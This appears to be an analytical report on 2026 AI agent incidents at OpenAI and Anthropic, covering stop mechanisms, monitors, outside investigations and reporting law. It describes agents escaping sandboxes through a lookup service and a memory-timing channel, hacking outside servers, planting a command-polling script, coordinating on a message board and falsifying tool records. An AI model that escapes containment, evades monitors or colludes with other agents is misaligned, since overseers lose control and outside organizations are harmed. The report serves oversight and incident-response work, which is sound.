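These findings fit poorly with OpenAI's description of the incident as "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. The first agent known to have attacked the package server was filling in a spreadsheet during training, two months before the ExploitGym runs. Blocked tasks are not rare either, since OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to ensure every training problem can be solved as intended.

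OpenAI's main evidence that the setup mattered comes from a test it built afterwards to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from its public products. The blog post says these came from ChatGPT. The technical report says ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

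A drop that large would mean most of the danger depends on how a lab runs its model. But the harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it ran the test on the research model or what the starting rate was. If a model compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2%, and OpenAI would need about 1,500 runs without any cases to be 95% confident that the rate was below that.

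Even if the figure is accurate, a model that behaves well only under the right instructions still has an underlying tendency to misbehave. Labs often test research models without those instructions, as OpenAI did in July.

### The questions METR wanted answered

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. One group concerns the misbehavior itself: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

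The other group concerns the root cause. Investigators would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Besides rerunning the models, METR suggests searching the training data for similar incidents and running ablations, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its data to see what changes. An ablation could test OpenAI's theory directly. If a model trained without the rewarded break-ins still probed its surroundings as much, those rewards were not the main cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

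The investigation at OpenAI was much narrower. Wijk and colleagues list three of METR's topics that it left out: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how the behavior arose in training. These topics would help most in judging the model. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also examined whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehavior, and they concluded that it had. There is therefore independent evidence about the setup's role, but the account of what went wrong in training comes from OpenAI alone.

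The Decoder reports that in May METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in a study to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed. These incidents show that the problem is not confined to one benchmark, but the count does not measure how often a particular model would cause it.

To learn whether the July agents would have gone further, someone would have to run the research model again in a sealed simulation. Keeping the model shut down is sensible security, but it also prevents investigators from collecting the best evidence. OpenAI has not reported deleting the model's checkpoints, so the experiment may still be possible.

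## Stopping a run and deciding when to restart

An investigation can take weeks, but responders have to decide whether to stop the run before they know what happened. An alert pages someone, who stops the run or finds someone authorized to stop it. Responders then save the evidence and cut off the agents' remaining access, and eventually someone approves a restart. A failure at any of these steps can let the breach continue. At OpenAI, on-call staff let a run continue in June, and in September a run that should have stopped automatically didn't.

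OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the plan's procedures for judging how severe an incident is and notifying the right teams. Reports can come from monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press, so the staff observation in May and the alert in June both came through recognized channels. The additions OpenAI promised in August suggest where the plan had gaps. They include a list of behaviors that require escalation, such as attempts to get around another company's security controls, and a clear statement of who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. If those powers still needed clarifying in late August, responders in July may well have been unsure who held them.

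*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) summarizes a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that recommends companies set such triggers and assign each person's role before anything goes wrong. But the plan was for models already released to the public, and the model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release.

### Stopping without destroying evidence

The quickest way to stop an agent is to delete its container, but this also deletes the memory, the running processes and any unsaved files. Leaving the container alone preserves this evidence but gives the agent more time to act.

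A lab can halt an AI agent without changing its container by cutting off the model's output, which the agent needs to choose its next action. Responders don't have this option with a human intruder. Cutting off the output isn't enough by itself, because scripts the agent has already started will keep running. At Hugging Face, for example, agents installed a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Halting the agent that wrote the script would not have stopped the script, and another agent could have kept giving it commands.

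| Action | What it stops | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse model output | New decisions by the agent | Scripts already started keep running |
| Cut the network | Remote commands and outgoing data | Open connections close before anyone can trace them |
| Copy memory and disk | Nothing | Takes time, and anything still running can change the data |
| Revoke credentials | Use of stolen logins | Legitimate jobs that share a login also fail |
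| Delete the container | Everything inside it | Unsaved evidence is lost |

This order is reasonable for most runs because the first two steps are quick and destroy little. If an agent holds working credentials for another organization's systems, revoking them should come first, because a copy may already be in use elsewhere.

OpenAI faced the same tension over the outside storage account that agents had used in July. It used a controlled process to preserve the public files there and then remove them. Deleting everything immediately would have destroyed the credentials that led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face, but the files stayed public while OpenAI copied them, and some contained working secrets.

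### What OpenAI shut down, and in what order

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym launches, initially denied all outbound traffic from research containers, and cut their access to the package server |
| By July 23 | It shut down workloads using the research model's family and locked the weights |
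| July 25 | It stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| July 29 | It found and shut down another checkpoint from the family |

OpenAI dealt with the evaluation first, then the network and finally the model. Closing the network early made sense because it restricted every agent, including any that responders had not identified. But the family of models behind most of the attack may have remained in use for up to three days after OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. It is also unclear what was left to stop on July 25 if all of the family's workloads had ended by July 23.

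Responders had no quick way to find and stop all the affected runs. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. Blocking new launches was as important as stopping existing runs, because a researcher or an automated scheduler could otherwise have started the same evaluation again.

Anthropic acted on weaker evidence. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day its review found suspicious transcripts, before it had confirmed any incidents. If the suspicion had been wrong, Anthropic would have lost a few days of testing.

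### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted a similar presumption for its most serious alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after OpenAI's monitors flag a concern. The safety, security and research teams are paged about any likely violation of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

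The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. However, that alert came from a network security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning and actions, so the rule may not cover such alerts. It should cover severe alerts from either source.

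OpenAI has not published its alert volumes, but invented numbers can illustrate how much responder time and run time the rule might take up. Suppose a lab always has 500 runs going, or 12,000 run-hours a day. Suppose also that every page is false, that each takes a responder half an hour, and that responders can clear three-quarters of them in time to prevent a pause. Each of the rest causes a four-hour pause.

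| False pages a day | Pauses | Run-hours lost | Share of capacity | Responders needed on duty at all times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| 120 | 30 | 120 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 | 10% | 25 |

At 12 or even 120 pages a day, pauses waste little computing power compared with what the monitoring uses, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Staff time becomes a problem before lost computing time does. Pages also arrive in clusters, so a team that is large enough on average will sometimes have a queue longer than half an hour. The rule would then pause runs that nobody had looked at, which is safe but would tempt responders to clear alerts quickly.

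The amount of lost capacity depends even more on how many runs each alert pauses. If the suspected fault is in a service that every run uses, responders may have to pause all 500 runs. Three four-hour pauses of this kind a day would take away half the lab's capacity, even with only 12 false pages. Yet pausing one run at a time would have done little in July, when about 1,200 agents were sharing a message board. OpenAI's rule refers only to "the activity", so responders need to know in advance when to extend a pause to other runs.

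The rule can also fail because someone dismisses a real alert. If a real breach occurred once a month, responders would see about 360 false pages for each real one at the lowest volume in the table, and 36,000 at the highest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar failure at the company, where human reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

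The duty to pause applies only if the alert is classed as severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, in which the company withdrew internal access to a long-running model after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. It checked the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model had tried without good reason to log in to other employees' containers, but failed. Attempts to get around a boundary are on OpenAI's planned list of triggers, but nobody will have to pause the run if staff rate such an attempt as minor.

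### How the rule worked in September

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions. It was supposed to find the person who wrote a certain blog post by searching a stored copy of the web, but the search tool returned irrelevant results. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent found that the service for looking up website addresses could still reach the public internet. The agent used it to contact an outside chatbot, tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, and then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen included clues from its task, and the other four asked for better ways to get online.

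According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the rule allows, before someone stopped it by hand.

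NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run failed to stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Responders may have assumed the run was acceptable because the system hadn't stopped it. An automatic stop that fails silently can therefore be worse than having none, because people may wait for it or assume that a run it hasn't stopped is acceptable. A simple remedy is to show responders whether the system has received a stop order and whether the model is still producing output.

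OpenAI's earlier test of its new monitors could not have revealed this weakness. The company replayed the July activity and found that an alert would have gone out around 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But agents first got back online about 76 hours before they took files from Hugging Face, so the replay may have counted from a later escape, on the night of July 9. If so, it doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the first one. A replay also can't test whether people act on an alert. To test that, a lab has to run drills in which staff receive a realistic page without warning and someone times how long it takes to stop the run.

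### A central way to halt a job

In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which can block a job's access to model output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets its own ID. When the job requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks Control Room to see whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the engine rejects the job's further requests.

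A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the engines briefly store earlier permissions to cope with the volume of requests. During the Hugging Face attack, agents took an action every 22 seconds on average, so a 35-second delay would have allowed one or two more actions. Thirty minutes would have allowed about 80, and two and a half hours about 400. The time people take to decide therefore matters far more than the 35-second delay. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor can also send the stop order itself, which could avoid the human delay.

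OpenAI put the control in the inference engines, which are few and much more uniform than the code of individual jobs. Researchers constantly change that code, so an ordinary edit could remove a check placed there. Control Room also fails closed, so all requests are refused if the service goes down. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, which matters because such a model would not need Control Room's permission.

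CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a halted job may keep running without model output, so responders still have to deal with any scripts or stolen credentials. The article adds that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. Because a stop order applies to one job ID, responders to a breach like July's would first need a list of all the jobs involved.

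### Anthropic's automatic block

Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations to detect when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Ending a run as soon as a classifier flags an action prevents harm that a 30-minute rule would allow, but it requires a very low false alarm rate in long runs. Claude Mythos 5's attack through PyPI ran to 1,881 actions. If a classifier wrongly flagged one action in 10,000, with each error independent of the others, it would wrongly end about 17% of runs of that length. At one in 100,000, it would end about 2%. Anthropic doesn't give the actual rate. Losing a few evaluation runs is usually tolerable, though, and staff can rerun them.

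The classifier is harder to use in training, because a model that loses rewards whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how in its August account.

### What should be true before a restart

OpenAI restarted the run on July 7, and agents got back online a day later, which shows why fixing the known flaw isn't enough. Before restarting, a lab also has to consider flaws nobody has found and whatever made the agents look for a way out.

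After the July attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might have internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then judged each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many workloads involving Astra could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

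Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by August 31, but some still needed a manual review or a newer classifier. The company had used a stricter version of this procedure in April, before any of the summer's incidents became known. For about a month, it froze changes to its training environments, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or exploitable rewards, and reinstated those only after repairs. This is slow, but it addresses a likely cause of misbehavior as well as the weaknesses a misbehaving model might exploit.

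In September, after stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Business Standard quotes two conditions for ending the pause: OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to attack the system further to look for others. The company also abandoned the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalized the behavior. Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI says the stoppage lasted 11 days, counting from the incident on September 20.

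Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, in the search for other gaps, OpenAI's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of the few connections it had kept for functions such as logging and authentication. Each vulnerability gave limited internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a way to communicate through the timing of a processor's memory. If OpenAI had fixed only the address-lookup service, training could have resumed with many other ways out still open.

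If 1,000 attempts to escape all fail, the lab can be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, a training run with 100,000 episodes could still produce up to 300 escapes. To lower that figure to one, the lab would need about 300,000 attempts, all of them failures. Agents assigned to attack a sandbox try harder than most agents in training, so each of their failures should be stronger evidence that the sandbox is secure, but nobody knows how much stronger. These limits of testing are one reason to prefer a design that needs few connections.

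OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access and built a large indexed collection of stored web pages for them to use instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned in *Fortune* that disconnecting AI data centers would practically require research teams to move into them, and questioned whether the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's approach avoids most of that burden because it disconnects the models but lets researchers keep their remote access. But that access is also a connection, so the design still depends on keeping agents away from the systems that researchers use. Engadget reports that OpenAI will restore broader access when better safeguards justify it, but OpenAI has not said what improvements would be enough.

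### Safety cases and who signs them

OpenAI now organizes these decisions around safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acted as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case.

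The September incident shows how written assumptions can help. In its safety case, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the model did reach the internet, so one of the stated reasons for allowing the run was false. Other runs relied on the same network restrictions, which was a clear reason to pause them too. Without the written assumptions, staff might have treated the incident as a fault in a single run.

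A safety case needs a rigorous review, but the people who approve it may also want the run to continue. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have several senior managers review each case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto it. Those in charge of a run would be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident response. The run would pause automatically if no one acknowledged a high-priority alert. Giving several managers a veto makes a careless restart less likely, though all of them work for OpenAI.

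thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wrote that the full set of guidelines would put labs "miles ahead" of current practice but might still not be enough. OpenAI itself calls them early guidelines, and they cover reinforcement learning rather than every use of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach in November, with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

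The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes broader guidance from US agencies, a set of ten practices published on October 16 (SI stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI). The agencies recommend shutdown policies that also cover monitor failures and tampering with monitors, so losing a monitor can be a reason to stop a run. Labs should preserve model weights and environments as far as an investigation needs them. Before restarting agents, labs should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

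Checking the shutdown mechanism is especially important after September. A lab could do this with little effort by starting a harmless job, sending a stop order and confirming that the model stops producing output. The practices are voluntary, so a lab under pressure to finish a model could skip the check.

### Conditions for outside evaluators

Anthropic's summer incidents took place in an outside company's environments, so better controls inside Anthropic would not have been enough. The company has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows. External evaluations resumed with these practices in place.

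By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model. Evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

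Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and may lead a model to conclude that the real internet is simulated. A monitor should also be given the scope of the exercise and end any run that goes outside it.

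Evaluators must also confirm that each task can be solved in principle. But a check before the run would not have helped in the two Anthropic incidents in which the target became unreachable partway through. Evaluators would need to keep checking that the target is available and end the run when it isn't.

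## Who checks the lab's account

A lab that investigates its own breach holds nearly all the evidence and decides which questions to pursue, and bad findings can drive away customers or end up in court. This can distort the result without anyone lying, if staff stop investigating a little sooner when the answer is reassuring.

According to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the statement back. In thezvi's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic corrected itself through its own experiments, but an outsider with the transcripts might have challenged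 the claim before lawmakers read it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the July attack had better terms than some of METR's earlier work with OpenAI. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post about the review to OpenAI for approval. In 2026, OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood Research could describe the general scope and terms of their work, though it could still remove any other information that wasn't public.

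The three investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, on August 5–6 and August 15–16. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed.

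OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It told the team that it chose June 26 because agents first gained administrator control of the package server that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are sensible for a study of that attack. But almost all the transcripts were from July 7 or later, so the team looked closely at about one week of the nearly eight between the agents getting online in May and responders beginning to stop them.

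The investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Wijk and colleagues write that they could request data and question staff, and that they spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so some passages appear only in paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal research model.

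OpenAI could remove facts from the public report, but readers have one safeguard against harmful redactions. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI and the investigators had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the investigators could have used that statement to warn readers that something important was missing.

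The investigation's narrow scope is a more serious limitation. The team did not assess how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. It also did not examine whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, or whether the research model might have produced training data for public models. These questions matter most for judging whether OpenAI could safely restart, and the investigation left OpenAI to answer them.

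### The critics and the investigators' reply

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood, one of the two organizations that did the investigation, told The New York Times that it had covered only a small part of the events, and "arguably not even the most important parts". Shlegeris thinks the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. He seems right, because by July 19 agents were administrators of a research cluster, and an agent with that much control might be able to alter the records that later investigators would rely on.

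Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders can examine their systems. This is a good answer to the claim that trade secrets rule out deeper access. But inspectors in those industries have legal powers, while OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily and, as Platformer notes, did not have to publish this much detail. If the investigators had insisted on a wider scope and OpenAI had refused, there might have been no outside report. Khlaaf's comparison therefore supports giving investigators legal powers more than it supports expecting them to bargain harder.

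Investigators who depend on a company's invitation can soften their report even when the company doesn't ask for a change. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond its redactions, and they changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response. They stand by their claims and conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a reader can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

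Still, METR does criticize companies it depends on for access. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions.

The investigators' main reply to the criticism is that OpenAI's cooperation sets an excellent precedent. The return visits support this view, since OpenAI supplied more data each time the team noted gaps in a draft. The prospect of those gaps being made public probably gave OpenAI a reason to do so.

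But the visits also show that the original two days were too short. Cotra told The New York Times that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days. The team learned how intricately the agents had organized themselves only on its last day. A report based on the first visit would have missed that and the falsified tool records. It would make more sense to end such an investigation when new data stops changing the main conclusions than on a date chosen before anyone has seen the data. METR had also proposed in July, as The Decoder reported, that independent researchers should lead investigations of serious incidents or review the developer's own. The team's work at OpenAI fell short of both, since it did not lead the company's investigation and had agreed not to assess it.

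### Longer access at Anthropic

METR negotiated much broader terms for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents.

| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, from September |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, almost all from July 7 to 13 | Wide access, including outside the period of the incidents |
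| Staff | Nine researchers answered questions | Employees may share confidential information |

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, although an extension formally needs Anthropic's consent. The agreement was useful even before the investigation was under way, because staff found the January break-in while collecting transcripts for METR.

In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers the same level of access as its employees to assess its risks more generally. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security companies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank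 examination, but Krell noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and have decades of examined process behind them. Researchers with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee, so a small team might spend most of its capacity keeping up.

Krell is right that six people can't certify a whole lab, but they can test a specific argument. A review that METR published on October 20 shows how useful that can be. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher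 risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but the reason for that agreement will stop applying as models become more capable.

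### When the victims found out

In the summer's cases, the labs were slow to tell the owners of the affected systems, mostly because the labs didn't know about the attacks.

| Affected party | When the agents were active | When the lab made contact about its agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 20 |
| Three organizations that Claude attacked | April or later | Anthropic sent word on July 27 |
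| A fourth organization that Claude attacked | January | August or September |
| Host of six wikis | Between May and July | Hours after Reuters took its findings to OpenAI |

Hugging Face needed the notice least, since it had already shut the agents out and published its own disclosure. Mint's *Not just Hugging Face*, citing Reuters, reports that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the attack. The notice mattered more to the organizations that Claude had attacked, because the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks and might never have found out otherwise. Anthropic has since notified all the affected parties, but it told the organization attacked in January at least six months after the attack.

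OpenAI disclosed the other break-ins in stages. Engadget's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face* describes an update to the company's July post, which explained how agents had used the four outside accounts during the attack. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two. OpenAI also said that agents had accessed a "few accounts" in other evaluations.

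OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services, but that may not be enough, because the account holder is often someone else. The account on the cloud service Modal belonged to a customer who had left a way for anyone on the internet to run code there. Modal's own systems were intact, so the customer needed to fix the problem. A lab should ask the service to pass on the warning and then check that the account holder received it.

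### The websites OpenAI had not mentioned

OpenAI's agents had also left messages on public websites, which OpenAI's accounts of the incident did not mention. Researchers first reported that the agents had turned a German-language wiki into a message board for cheating on tests. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters article republished by The Standard, then reported that six individuals or groups had found more sites, including old hobbyist wikis, sites for storing text, and link shorteners run by two universities.

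The investigators suspect that the agents had research questions to answer and were allowed only to read the web. Some older sites let visitors make edits using nonstandard commands, so the agents could write to them. This was closer to spam than to hacking, though the operator of the German wiki spent hours cleaning up.

The claim that there were more than ten sites looks solid. Many of the investigators matched text from the German wiki with identical text left elsewhere at around the same time, which is hard to explain by chance. Others matched usernames or the obscure questions the agents were working on, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced the traffic to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but that is weaker evidence because many other companies use it too. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten.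 OpenAI did not directly answer questions about the number. The University of Toronto said OpenAI had since contacted it about possible activity on the university's link shortener.

The total is much less certain. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites, while the group that found the German wiki counted 23. If two groups search independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of the total:

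*N* ≈ (18 × 23) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of sites on both lists. If the lists shared 15 sites, the estimate would be about 28, and if they shared ten, about 41. Reuters doesn't give the overlap, though it reports that most of the investigators identified the same core set. The estimate would probably be too low in any case, because both groups would tend to find the same easy-to-find sites.

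OpenAI said that a broader review had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". Like Anthropic's statement about its wider search, this does not rule out milder cases, and the range of possible cases is wide because OpenAI's threshold was the worst incident it knew of. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework for reporting misaligned behavior in training, evaluation and deployment. The framework would be most useful if it included minor cases, since the agents' notes to one another in May were also minor.

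### What the law requires

Three sets of rules say when a developer must report an incident to a government.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice an appropriate authority such as the police |
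| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A "serious incident", which in the Code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay" in the Act; five days for such a breach in the Code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

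California's threshold is high. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
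- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

The published accounts of the July attack report no injuries and no damage on that scale, so only the last kind could apply. Either OpenAI or a regulator could reasonably win a dispute over whether it does. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a benchmark's scorer, which is neither a control nor a monitor. The regulator could answer that the agents falsified the same transcripts that monitors and human reviewers use, and that ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception of the developer. The regulator would also have to show that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

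Anthropic's incidents are less likely to fall under SB 53's reporting requirement. Claude broke into the systems of four real organizations, but Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. If so, the law probably did not require a report, even though Claude had compromised outsiders' databases.

The EU rules fit these cases better because the Code of Practice lists cyberattacks. The Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Meta has not, so only the Act's vaguer deadline applies to its case. But the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so OpenAI's duty under EU rules to report the largest known attack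 by AI agents could depend on them.

Under all three rules, the report goes to a government body and not to the victim. California also exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. If a lab says nothing in public, outsiders can't tell whether it has reported the incident or decided that it didn't have to.

### When the clock starts

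The deadlines run from the moment a company knows about an incident, and OpenAI had several such moments. The next table shows when reports would have been due counting from each one, assuming that the event met the threshold and that New York's law was already in force.

| What OpenAI knew | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26: staff saw the message board and internet access | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
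| June 27: responders traced a port sweep to the agents | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5: responders found the package server compromised | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 20: responders found Hugging Face credentials | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

Agents first extracted files from a Hugging Face server on July 11. If the reporting deadlines had run from May, all three reports would have been due at least a month before that, but if they ran from July 20, none would have been due until the attack was over. OpenAI told the public on July 21, well within every deadline in the last row, so a shorter deadline would have changed nothing. A report in May might have prompted a regulator to ask why agents in a sealed environment were online, but it would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and acted.

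A deadline that starts only when a lab finds a breach also gives the lab a reason not to look. Between January and August, no deadline applied to Claude's first break-in because Anthropic hadn't found it. A lab can comply without ever searching its old transcripts, but if it searches 481 million of them, it may find something it has to report.

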